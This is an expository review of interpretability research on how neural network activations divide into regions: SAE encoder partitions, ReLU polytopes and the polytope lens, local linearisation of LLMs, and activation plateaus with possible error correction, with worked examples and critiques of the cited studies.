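In the example, leaving out the constant $c$, the reconstruction is $x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2$ in the first region and $x_1 d_1 + (x_1+x_2-2)\,d_3$ in the second, so feature 1 contributes the same term to both. At the border point (2, 1), the reconstruction jumps from $2d_1 + d_2$ to $2d_1 + d_3$, so two almost identical activations can get different descriptions. A ReLU SAE doesn't have such jumps, because a feature's score is zero at the boundary where it switches on.

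A set of features may have no region. If a ReLU SAE used the same three features, feature 3 could never be active alone, because $x_1 + x_2$ can't exceed 2 unless at least one coordinate is positive. The other seven possible sets each have a region.

### Accuracy or a shared vocabulary

Budd and colleagues also describe k-means as a simple autoencoder, which an SAE generalises by letting the reconstruction vary within each region.

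They then ask what the most accurate affine map in each region would be if regions didn't have to share decoder vectors. The answer is the region's mean plus its main directions of variation, found by PCA on the activations in that region. The best number of directions can differ between regions. This is close to the mixture of factor analyzers that Shafran and colleagues use. In a small test on 100 points from three clusters in a plane, the SAE had lower error than k-means but higher error than k-means with one PCA direction per cluster.

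Fitting PCA separately in each region improves accuracy but makes the results harder to interpret, because the first coordinate in one region is unrelated to the first coordinate in another. An SAE feature has the same decoder vector wherever it is active, so researchers can use it to identify what two regions have in common. One SAE feature can represent happiness across hundreds of thousands of regions if happiness adds the same vector in every context, but it would not capture differences in that vector between contexts.

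### Which concepts suit which SAE

An SAE feature is useful for interpretation if it is active for only one concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of encoder can therefore find only concepts whose shape matches the set of activations that activate a feature.

A feature in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate its concept only if that boundary separates the concept from all the others. Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. Any flat boundary that puts the middle concept on the active side puts at least one of its neighbours there too.

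A TopK feature is active only when its score is among the k highest, so the region where it is active can have a more flexible shape. In the three-feature example, feature 3 is active at (3, 0) and at (0, 3), but not halfway between them at (1.5, 1.5), where the other two scores are higher. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that TopK suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK also uses the same number of features for every activation, so it assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

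One experiment tested separability with clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. Clusters far from the origin were easier to separate with a straight line than those near it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster, but never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster that no line could isolate. TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

In another experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $K$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. This would be expected if a cluster varies equally in all its directions, since a few fixed directions can then capture only a small share of the variance. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more features for the clusters with more dimensions.

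Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems. It stores a prototype for each feature and computes the squared distance from the activation to every prototype. It multiplies these distances by a constant $-\lambda$ and applies sparsemax, which turns the results into weights that add up to 1, many of them zero. For squared distances of 1, 1.5 and 4, $\lambda = 1$ gives the weights 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With $\lambda = 2$ the weights are 1, 0 and 0, so only the nearest prototype remains active, as in a Voronoi partition. SpaDE thus lies between a clustering method and an ordinary SAE.

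SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 for both the separable and the non-separable cluster, though it sometimes split a concept into smaller pieces. It also did best on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech, and on DINOv2's activations for ten classes of photographs. On the photographs, its best features matched a few classes perfectly, including the tench (a fish) and the French horn.

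These experiments support the claim that the encoder's geometry limits what an SAE can find, but they don't refute the counting argument. Hindupur and colleagues studied only mutually exclusive concepts, for which a partition needs at most one region per concept. SpaDE's weights also add up to 1, so a second concept can gain weight only if the first loses some. A harder test would include activations that carry several independent concepts.

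### Combining several features

The separability experiment tested features one at a time. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study groups of features in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as a set of activations and look for a group of SAE features that are all active on every activation in the set but never all active together elsewhere in the data.

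Whether ReLU features can isolate a concept depends on the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. One feature can isolate the concept if and only if this hull doesn't meet the hull of all the other activations, though the precise condition also takes limit points into account. A group of features can isolate the concept as long as no other activations lie in its hull, because each feature can exclude different activations.

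For the three concepts at distances 1, 2 and 3, one feature could be active above 1.5 and another below 2.5. Together they isolate the middle concept, because it is the only one that activates both. However, no group of ReLU features can isolate a ring from a disc at its centre in this way, because the ring's convex hull contains the disc.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in trained SAEs. For a cluster surrounded by other clusters, the F1 of a ReLU SAE rose from 0.405 with one feature to 0.887 with seven. For photographs of tench, represented by DINOv3 activations, it rose from 0.446 to 0.768 with five features. The gain was smaller for one-star restaurant and shop reviews on Yelp, from 0.541 to 0.590 with three. A feature that looks polysemantic on its own may supply a useful boundary when combined with others. But 12 of the 15 concepts in the study got their best score from a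 single TopK feature, perhaps because competition between features already gives each one several boundaries.

Groups of features could represent many more concepts than single features. For example, 1,000 features can form 166,667,500 different groups of up to three. This is only an upper limit on the number of concepts these groups can represent, because the features in many groups may never be active together, and different groups may select the same activations.

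Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of tokens as concepts. For each letter, they took the feature with the smallest active region that covered at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these regions matched their letter closely. The region for "b", for example, also contained "getBean" and "listBox", as if the feature responded to a "b" near the start of a token or of a word inside it.

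The regions rarely preserved the relations between concepts either. Tokens that start with "tw" are a subset of those that start with "t", but the region for "tw" lay inside the one for "w". Of 58,104 such pairs of prefixes, only 0.8% had regions nested in the same way, and in 39% both prefixes had the same region. Spelling is a narrow test, and an SAE might do better with concepts that matter more to a language model. Still, weekday names had their own features, and 60% of these lay outside the region for "time".

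A simple rule fitted 31% of the intersections of two regions well. In one case, one feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs about sorting, and both were active on "add", "insert" and "delete". Other intersections had no apparent meaning, even though the two features were often active together.

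## Regions drawn by a network's ReLU units

A model with ReLU units has regions that follow from its own weights, while an SAE's regions come from a network that researchers add. A ReLU unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$ computes $\max(0,\ w\cdot x+b)$ from the activation $x$ of the layer before. The points where $w\cdot x+b=0$ form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. On one side the unit is on, and on the other it is off and outputs zero. The weights determine the hyperplane's orientation, and the constant shifts it. A layer's hyperplanes cut the space into polytopes, some of which extend to infinity.

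### Four regions and their codes

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and the output

$$f(x,y)=\max(0,x)+\max(0,y-1).$$

The first unit switches at the vertical line $x=0$ and the second at the horizontal line $y=1$. The two lines cut the plane into four regions, and each region has a code that records which units are on:

| Region | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x\le 0$, $y\le 1$ | 00 | $0$ |
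| $x>0$, $y\le 1$ | 10 | $x$ |
| $x\le 0$, $y>1$ | 01 | $y-1$ |
| $x>0$, $y>1$ | 11 | $x+y-1$ |

Each region is exactly homogeneous in effect in one sense, because a single affine function holds throughout it. An input's region therefore determines how the output responds to small changes, but not the output itself. For example, the points (1,0) and (100,0) share region 10, and adding 0.5 to $x$ adds 0.5 to the output at both, but their outputs are 1 and 100. The points (−0.1,0) and (0.1,0) have similar outputs, 0 and 0.1, even though they lie in different regions.

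If we apply the centroid test from the opening section and replace (1,0) and (3,0) with their centroid (2,0), the outputs 1 and 3 both become 2. The average output stays correct because the function is affine, but the difference between the two inputs is lost.

Different inputs can also have the same output. All of region 00 gives 0, and the points (2,0) and (0,3) both give 2. Beshkov (2026), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, uses polytopes to find which inputs a ReLU network maps to the same output. This happens when the affine function flattens a polytope, as in region 00, or when the outputs of two polytopes overlap, as with 10 and 01. In the experiments, training reduced the volume of the overlapping regions but tended to increase their number.

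### More layers

Suppose a second layer contains one unit that computes $\max(0, f-2)$. Its boundary is the set of points where $f=2$, which is the line $x=2$ in region 10, the diagonal $x+y=3$ in region 11 and the line $y=3$ in region 01. The boundary therefore bends wherever it meets a boundary of the first layer. It doesn't enter region 00, where $f$ is always 0, so the network now has seven regions, although three units allow eight codes.

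The new unit is on in parts of three of the original regions, and it computes a different function in each: $x-2$, $x+y-3$ or $y-3$. Knowing only that this unit is on doesn't tell us which function applies. Beshkov makes the same point about codes taken from one layer, and stacks the codes of all layers up to that point. With two hidden layers, the network's output is

$$f(x)=W_3Q_2\big(W_2Q_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3 ,$$

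where each $Q$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Once the code fixes $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, everything except $x$ is a constant.

### OpenBox

A single input is therefore enough to find the affine function of its region. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, built an explanation method called OpenBox on this fact:

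1. Run an input through the network and record the state of every hidden unit.
2. Multiply out the weight matrices with these states held fixed, which gives one affine score per class.
3. Read off the coefficients, which show how much each input feature, such as a pixel, counts for or against a class.
4. Write each unit's state as an inequality on the input, and drop the inequalities that don't border the region. The rest explain why the input belongs to this region.
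5. Repeat this for the other training inputs, storing each new code once.

For the input (3,0) in the four-region network, OpenBox would return the function $x$ and the conditions $x>0$ and $y\le 1$.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small greyscale images of clothing. One network distinguished ankle boots from bags, and another distinguished coats from pullovers. OpenBox reproduced both networks' predictions exactly, as the algebra guarantees. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's predictions around one input, gave predictions that were far from the network's on coats and pullovers.

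OpenBox gave the same explanation for a picture and its nearest neighbour in about half the cases. In the other half, the two pictures presumably lay in different polytopes. An explanation can change abruptly at a boundary between polytopes, even if the pictures on either side look almost identical.

An exact explanation may still be hard to understand. The coefficients for coats and pullovers looked cluttered until Chu and colleagues retrained the network with non-negative, sparse weights. The coefficients then highlighted collars and shoulders, and test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%.

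In the boots-and-bags network with these constraints, a single polytope contained 3,991 of the 4,000 boots and 3,997 of the 4,000 bags used in training, so its purity is only about 50%. The network applies the same affine function throughout the polytope, and this function separated boots from bags with 99.9% accuracy. The border between the classes runs through the middle of the polytope, so inputs that share an affine function can still differ in meaning.

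### Too many polytopes to list

A network with $N$ ReLU units has up to $2^N$ codes. Many of them never occur, like the eighth code in the example above. Beshkov cites a result by Hanin and Rolnick that the number of polytopes is on the order of

$$\frac{(TN)^n}{n!},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $T$ is a constant. With two inputs, 1,000 units and $T=1$, this gives 500,000, which is tiny compared with $2^{1000}$. But the number of inputs is in the exponent. For a picture with 784 pixels and a network with 10,000 units, the same formula gives a number with about 1,200 digits.

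Nobody could read such a list, and no dataset could contain an example for each entry. Most of the list would also be repetitive, since neighbouring polytopes usually have similar functions.

The data may occupy only a small fraction of the polytopes. Chu and colleagues counted the codes in three small tasks:

| Task | Hidden units | Possible codes | Codes found | Codes found with constrained weights |
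|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

The OpenBox paper attributes the low counts to strong correlations between the states of units in successive layers. The counts also depend on the inputs, because OpenBox finds only codes that some training example produces. The first hidden layer of the boots-and-bags network has eight units, and eight hyperplanes normally divide a 784-dimensional space into all 256 possible cells. The network therefore probably has far more than 78 polytopes.

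These networks are also very small. In a network with thousands of units, almost every image may have its own code, in which case a list of occupied polytopes would be about as long as the dataset.

### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as the unit of interpretation. They started from a problem with the idea that features are directions, which is that scaling up an activation can change its meaning instead of only strengthening it. In the four-region network, doubling (1, 0.6) to (2, 1.2) crosses the line $y=1$, and the output rises from 1 to 2.2 instead of 2. In InceptionV1, scaling up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar changed the network's prediction to "cheetah".

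Each polytope has a spline code, which lists the on-off states of all units from one layer to some later layer. Two polytopes that share a boundary normally differ in the state of one unit, so their affine functions differ only by that unit's contribution. This difference is small unless the unit has unusually large weights. The Hamming distance between two spline codes, which is the number of units whose states differ, is therefore a rough measure of how differently the network transforms two activations.

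Black and colleagues derived three predictions:

- A direction with several meanings passes through several groups of polytopes, each with one meaning.
- Boundaries are denser between activations with different meanings than between activations with similar ones.
- When an activation grows or shrinks, the network's answer tends to change where the boundaries are dense.

### Clusters of activations and of codes

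To test the first prediction, they ran HDBSCAN on activations from InceptionV1 and from the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, an older language model. They judged that most clusters had a single meaning. They found clusters for particular kinds of animal in InceptionV1, and clusters for DNA strings and specific emotional states in the later layers of GPT-2.

They then clustered the spline codes of GPT-2 by Hamming distance. One cluster contained decimal points in numbers, another contained references to figures and tables, and a third contained spans of time. In earlier layers, "http" and "https" fell in the same cluster. The codes work well even though they discard all magnitudes, because each unit's state imposes an inequality on the activation, and thousands of inequalities together confine it to a small region.

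This is weak evidence for the prediction. The researchers judged the meanings by looking at examples, without labels or a purity score. They weren't always sure of the meaning. In the caption for one cluster, they suggest words followed by commas, or perhaps "conjunctive pronouns". Clustering the activations also doesn't use polytopes, and Black and colleagues themselves expect any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations or codes to find clusters with one meaning.

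In the online discussion of the paper, one reader distinguished two claims that the experiment might support. The first is that similar inputs have similar full activation vectors, which most people would expect. The second is that the values along a single polysemantic direction fall into clusters, each with its own meaning. The experiment tested the first claim, but only the second would be strong evidence for the polytope lens. La Rosa and colleagues came closer to testing the second by studying five ranges per neuron, though their formulas described even the highest range poorly.

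Black and colleagues also compared code clusters with directions. They used NMF to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small and checked which clusters contained the activations most similar to each direction. Most of the directions appeared to have one meaning throughout, whereas a strong version of the polytope lens would predict that even these directions change meaning as they cross boundaries. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions stay coherent across all the polytopes of a layer, which makes it less urgent to describe the layer by regions.

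### Boundaries between classes

For the second prediction, they measured the density of boundaries between the activations $a$ and $b$ of two images as

$$\frac{H(a,b)}{\lVert a-b\rVert},$$

where $H$ is the Hamming distance between the codes. (A unit that switches on and off again between $a$ and $b$ doesn't count, so $H$ is a lower limit on the number of boundaries crossed.) Dividing by the distance is necessary because images of different classes lie further apart and would have more boundaries between them anyway.

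In a trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained copy, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference grew in layers closer to the output, which makes sense if early layers mostly represent lines and curves that many classes share.

The effect is small, as Black and colleagues acknowledge, and they start the axis of their plot at 80% to make it visible. The $p$-value of about $10^{-46}$ shows that the difference is unlikely to be a sampling accident, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

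Geometry could also produce a small difference. If a layer's hyperplanes all pass through the origin in random directions, the share of them that separates two activations is proportional to the angle between the activations. For activations of length one that are 60° apart, a third of the hyperplanes separate them and the distance is 1, so the ratio of share to distance is 0.33. At 90° it is 0.5/1.41, or 0.35. The density is thus 6% higher for the pair that is further apart, although the hyperplanes have nothing to do with meaning. The untrained network doesn't rule this out, because its activations may not place images of the same class much closer together than other images.

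Another measurement by Black and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem. They moved step by step from one image's activation to another's and estimated the density around each position from 150 random points nearby. In an early layer, the density was highest in the middle of the path, where the network's answer changed most often. They describe the trend as relatively weak and the evidence as tentative.

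### Scaling an activation

The third prediction was only partly correct. When Black and colleagues shrank an activation towards the origin, it passed through a dense band of boundaries, about halfway there for the two images they show. They found such a band in every direction they tried, even for random noise, but not in an untrained network. They suspect that the band is related to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, but don't claim to understand it.

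As the activation was made longer, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the network's answer often changed anyway. Within one layer, this decline is unavoidable, since a straight line can cross each hyperplane only once. But the changes of answer contradict the prediction that they occur where boundaries are dense. Boundaries therefore seem to mark how small an activation can become before its meaning changes, but not how large.

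In the four-region network, the answer can change without the input crossing a region boundary. Suppose that in region 10 the score for "cat" is $x$ and the score for "dog" is $0.5x+1$. The answer changes from dog to cat at $x=2$, but no unit switches there. The boots and bags that shared one polytope are a real example.

### Do polytopes show anything about meaning?

The same reader doubted that transformers could make much use of polytopes. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a roughly fixed length every time a block reads from it. This preserves a vector's direction but may move it out of a bounded polytope and into another. The amount of rescaling also depends on everything else the vector represents, so the model can't easily control it. This should push a model towards meaningful directions instead of meaningful polytopes.

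Sharkey agreed that this was reasonable, but replied that directions and polytopes can both be meaningful. If every boundary passes through the origin, each polytope is a cone, and rescaling an activation never takes it out of its cone. In the four-region network, replacing $y-1$ with $y$ would turn the regions into the four quadrants. He added that polytopes matter only for what a purely linear model can't explain. Each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to account for that nonlinearity somewhere.

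The reader answered that the theory of features as directions does not require a linear network. Researchers using it interpret the directions before and after each nonlinear step, then study how the step turns one set into the other. Every ReLU network computes with polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence is not evidence that they are meaningful. Proponents of the polytope lens have to show that polytopes make a network easier to understand.

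The comparison with an untrained network is the best answer to this objection. It suggests that training moves the boundaries in a way somewhat related to the classes. But a few percent more boundaries between a dog and a car explains little about how the network distinguishes them. Black and colleagues write that they are not sure whether polytopes are worth the loss of globally valid directions.

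Like other partitions, polytopes have trouble with activations that carry several concepts. Another reader asked how polytopes could separate "sunny day" from "duck" in a photograph of a duck on a sunny day. The researchers called this a major open question. They suggested looking for directions in the space of codes, several of which could apply to one input, but expected these directions to interact too much to simply be added together.

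### Smooth activation functions

Most current language models don't use ReLU units. Qwen 3, for example, uses Swish, which computes $z\,\sigma(z)$ from the unit's input $z$. The factor $\sigma(z)$ rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the unit has no point at which it switches on. Black and colleagues describe a way to extend the theory, in which $\sigma(z)$ acts as the probability that the unit is on. At $z=2$ this probability is 0.88, and the output is 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 0 = 1.76. The regions lose their sharp edges, and two inputs no longer share exactly the same affine function, however close they are. (GPT-2 has smooth units too, so its on-off codes were an approximation from the start.)

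*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) linearises the model separately for each input instead of using regions. The method runs the model on a text and records the nonlinear factors, such as $\sigma(z)$, the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step. When these are held constant, the rest of the computation is linear in the vectors that represent the input tokens. The resulting matrices reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 at full numerical precision.

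This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because one can write almost any function this way at a single point. At $x=3$, for instance, $x^2$ equals $3x$. Golden notes that the linear system is valid only for the exact input and not for its neighbourhood. A Swish unit at $z=2$ shows the difference from a polytope:

| | At $z=2$ | At $z=3$ | Slope at $z=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 1.76 | 2.86 | 1.09 |
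| Frozen version, $0.88z$ | 1.76 | 2.64 | 0.88 |

The frozen version gives the correct output at $z=2$ but the wrong rate of change. In a ReLU network, freezing the on-off states gives the correct output and rate of change everywhere in the polytope.

The matrices may still be useful for interpretation. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions accounted for most of each matrix. Many of the strongest directions corresponded to plausible next words, such as "most" and "one", or to words about bridges and the local area.

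Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, start from the model's last step, which is affine whatever units the earlier layers use. This step gives each token $j$ in the vocabulary the score $W_j\cdot h+b_j$, where $h$ is the final activation. The activations that give token $j$ the highest score form a cell, and the cells form a power diagram, the generalised Voronoi partition from the previous section. The centre and weight of each cell are

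$$c_j=\tfrac12 W_j,\qquad \nu_j=b_j+\tfrac14\lVert W_j\rVert^2 .$$

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells and a category as a union of cells, so the category "pet" consists of the cells for "dog", "cat" and so on. All activations in a cell have the same most likely next token, though its probability varies.

The weights can place a cell's centre inside another cell. If the only two tokens have the vectors (2,0) and (4,0) and no constants, the second wins wherever the first coordinate is positive, including at (1,0), the centre of the first token's cell. Ma and Wolfinger use such relations to look for hierarchies. They report that the weights help separate narrower from broader terms for "Dogs" in the model Phi-2, which distance alone can't do.

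They extend the cells to earlier layers by breaking each layer into piecewise-linear steps, and use this to read a token from an activation at any depth. They report that this can recover the correct fact when misleading text in the prompt interferes with the model's answer. In a model with smooth units, though, a decomposition like this can't be exact over a whole region, so it has to approximate the units or, like Golden's, hold for one input at a time.

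## Regions within which the output barely changes

The output usually changes little when a single unit switches, so the remaining option is to draw boundaries where the output does change. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues did this for language models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), and they call the areas between these boundaries stable regions.

### Moving from one prompt to another

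The method compares two prompts:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token. This gives two activations, $A$ and $B$.
2. Mix them in 50 steps, from pure $A$ to pure $B$.
3. For each mixture, run the first prompt again with the mixture in place of $A$.
4. Record the residual stream after the last layer, just before the model turns it into scores for the next token, and measure how far it is from that of the unmodified run.

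If $F(X)$ is the final activation when the first prompt runs with $X$ in place of $A$, the distance is

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B-A)) \rVert ,$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. Janiak and colleagues plot $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, which starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the output moved steadily from one end to the other, this relative distance would equal $\alpha$ and the curve would be a straight line.

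The prompt "The house at the end of the street was" can continue with "very" or "in". After "very", the top prediction of the small model Qwen2-0.5B is "quiet", and after "in" it is "a". The curve between these two prompts is flat, jumps, and is flat again. The difference between the scores of "quiet" and "a" changes in much the same way, so the model's prediction also changes at the jump. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the two activations lie in different stable regions.

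The other example is "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of", which ends in either "mist" or "dust". The curve is nearly straight, so they conclude that the two activations probably share a region.

They chose three pairs of each kind by hand. One of the "dissimilar" pairs differs only in whether a woman picks up the phone to call "her" or "him". These words are close in meaning, but the model predicts "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him". The boundaries may therefore reflect what comes next in the text more than what the words mean.

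### Training and size

Janiak and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and three Qwen2 models (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). They measured the sharpness of each curve by its steepest slope, which is 1 for a straight line.

Untrained models gave nearly straight curves. The jumps became sharper during training and were sharper in larger models. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. Replacing activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, instead of the first, gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump.

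Steeper curves could mean that the model has more regions or that the existing boundaries have become sharper. To check, the researchers took the plane through three activations in OLMo-7B and coloured each point by how close its output was to the outputs for those three activations. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. During training, patches of solid colour appeared and the borders between them narrowed, and in a few planes a region seemed to split. Both changes may therefore be happening, although a plane covers very little of a space with 4,096 dimensions.

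When two prompts differ only in their last token, putting $B$ into the first prompt gives exactly the output of the second. The unrelated prompts also differ in their earlier tokens, so putting in $B$ combines the beginning of one prompt with the final activation of another, which no text would produce. The 1,000 curves therefore show how the model responds to an activation from a different prompt, not how its output changes from one real text to another.

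Janiak and colleagues point out that they studied only a handful of fairly small models. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### What a straight curve shows

The straight curve between "mist" and "dust" is weaker evidence for a shared region than it looks, because dividing by $d(1)$ removes the size of the change. Two outputs that are 2 apart can have the same relative curve as two that are 80 apart.

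Almost any smooth function also looks straight over a short enough distance. If $A$ and $B$ are close together, then

$$d(\alpha) \approx \alpha\,\lVert J(B-A)\rVert ,$$

where the matrix $J$ holds the rates at which the output responds to small changes at $A$. Dividing by $d(1)$ leaves just $\alpha$, whatever $J$ is. The curve is therefore straight if both activations lie on a plateau, where $J$ is small, but also if both lie in the middle of a boundary, where it is large. In untrained models, the researchers themselves interpret straight curves as a sign that there are no regions at all. The unscaled distance $d(1)$ could tell these cases apart. If "mist" and "dust" give final activations that are much closer together than those of most prompt pairs, they probably do share a region.

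A larger comparison in Qwen2-0.5B has the same problem. Pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different ones. Janiak and colleagues see this as evidence that stable regions reflect similarity in meaning. But one of the low-slope pairs is "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", which have little in common except their last word. After a single layer, an activation probably still depends mostly on its own token, so $A$ and $B$ would be close and the curve would be straight in any case. The result for high-slope pairs isn't surprising either, since two random prompts usually end in different tokens.

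### Comparison with polytopes

Janiak and colleagues also claim that stable regions are much larger than the polytopes of Black and colleagues. The last layer of Qwen2-0.5B has 4,864 gates, which are smooth counterparts of ReLU units. They counted how many of these gates had different signs at the two ends of the path. Typically hundreds or thousands did, while the output seemed to jump only once.

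This shows that one jump can involve many gates, but not that a stable region contains many polytopes. The last layer's activations barely move while the output is flat, so most of that layer's gates may switch during the jump, which would crowd the polytopes into the narrow boundary. Counting the switches in every layer along the flat stretches would be a better test. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about size is indirect and that they haven't estimated the size or number of the regions.

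### How flat is a plateau?

Stable regions are also called activation plateaus, a term from an earlier report by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They rotated GPT-2 Small's activations in random directions while keeping their length the same. For activations from real text, the predicted probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 68% of its length. Random points from a normal distribution had no plateau around them.

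The output still responds to small changes within a plateau, but much less than at the boundary. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured the distance between final activations in the same model and found that it rises linearly before the jump.

The edge of a plateau therefore depends on how much change a researcher is willing to ignore. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student's thesis proposal, defines the plateau of an activation $a$ as the connected set of points around $a$ whose outputs lie within a distance $r$ of the output for $a$. The plateau for a larger $r$ contains the plateau for a smaller $r$.

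Plateaus defined this way need not form a partition. Suppose a network takes a single number and returns it unchanged, and $r = 1$. The plateau of 0 runs from −1 to 1 and the plateau of 1 runs from 0 to 2, so they overlap, and neither has a natural edge. The regions are well defined only if the jumps between them are so steep that their edges barely move over a wide range of $r$. Trained models come closer to meeting this condition than untrained ones because their jumps are sharper.

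### How the layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the part of the model that produces the jumps. They moved between pairs of prompts in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and recorded the activation $x$ after each layer. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activations for the two unmodified prompts, their relative distance is

$$\frac{\lVert x-x_A\rVert}{\lVert x-x_A\rVert+\lVert x-x_B\rVert} .$$

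The jump formed gradually across the layers, each of which flattened the plateaus a little more and made the boundary steeper. The effect was somewhat stronger in the earlier layers.

Several layers can together produce a sharp step even if each one changes its output gradually. Suppose each layer takes a point that is a fraction $t$ of the way from $x_A$ to $x_B$ and moves it to $3t^2 - 2t^3$. A point at 0.4 moves to 0.35 after one layer and to 0.10 after four, while a point at 0.6 moves to 0.90 after four. So after four layers, 80% of the change happens in the middle fifth of the path.

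Shinkle and Heimersheim tested which component causes the plateaus by freezing either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks, fixing each block's output at its average over the path. Freezing attention made little difference, but freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus. The curves were almost the same in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before each block. Rescaling is therefore not essential to the plateaus, although this version started as an ordinary GPT-2 and may have learned to replace what LayerNorm did.

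At the boundary, the MLP blocks responded much more strongly to small changes in their input. More neurons also switched on or off there, even relative to the distance covered in each step. This suggests that the output changes quickly where many polytope boundaries lie close together, which connects stable regions to the polytope lens. But these results come from example pairs in one older model.

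### Are plateaus a form of error correction?

In superposition, each active concept slightly changes the model's readings of others, because their directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a concept with strength 10 along one adds 1 to the reading along the other. These errors could build up from layer to layer unless the model removes them. Heimersheim and Mendel suggested that plateaus are a sign of this error correction, because a model that removes small errors would also remove small artificial changes.

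A commenter on their report objected that the results don't require superposition. Similar inputs usually have similar correct answers, so any model that works well should be insensitive to small changes around real activations. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment couldn't establish superposition, but thought some kind of error correction was still needed to explain the results.

The report also found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline for such comparisons.

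Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the more specific prediction that a model that corrects errors should respond more to a change along one concept's direction than to a change along a mixture of two. The reasoning is that such a model must suppress noise without suppressing the concepts themselves. They rotated activations in layer 2 by increasing angles, using pairs of directions and mixtures of the two directions in each pair, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold.

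Let $u$ and $v$ be the sizes of the shifts along the two directions, each measured in units of the shift that breaks the plateau on its own. The researchers fitted the mixtures that just break the plateau to the curve

$$u^p + v^p = 1 .$$

If $p = 2$, this is a circle, and an equal mixture needs the same total shift as a single direction. If $p$ is larger, the mixture needs a total shift $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large. This factor is 1.06 for $p = 2.4$ and approaches 1.41 as $p$ grows. In that limit, each direction has its own threshold, and shifting along one doesn't reduce the shift needed along the other.

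The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions are differences between the average activations of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO finds directions that have a large effect on later layers, without using labels. The last three rows are controls.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
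| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The result for contrastive directions held in five other models and for different layers and measures, with means between 2.24 and 2.63. Gradually rotating these directions towards random ones lowered $p$ from about 2.4 to 2. The study also found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the earlier exception may depend on the version of Gemma or on how plateaus are measured.

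The effect is consistent but small, since a mixture of two contrastive directions only has to go about 6% further than a single one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is probably larger, because their directions only approximate the model's own. In an artificial network with known concept directions, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to 2.3–2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8. This network had two layers and an unusual activation function, so it is a poor guide to the exact values in a language model.

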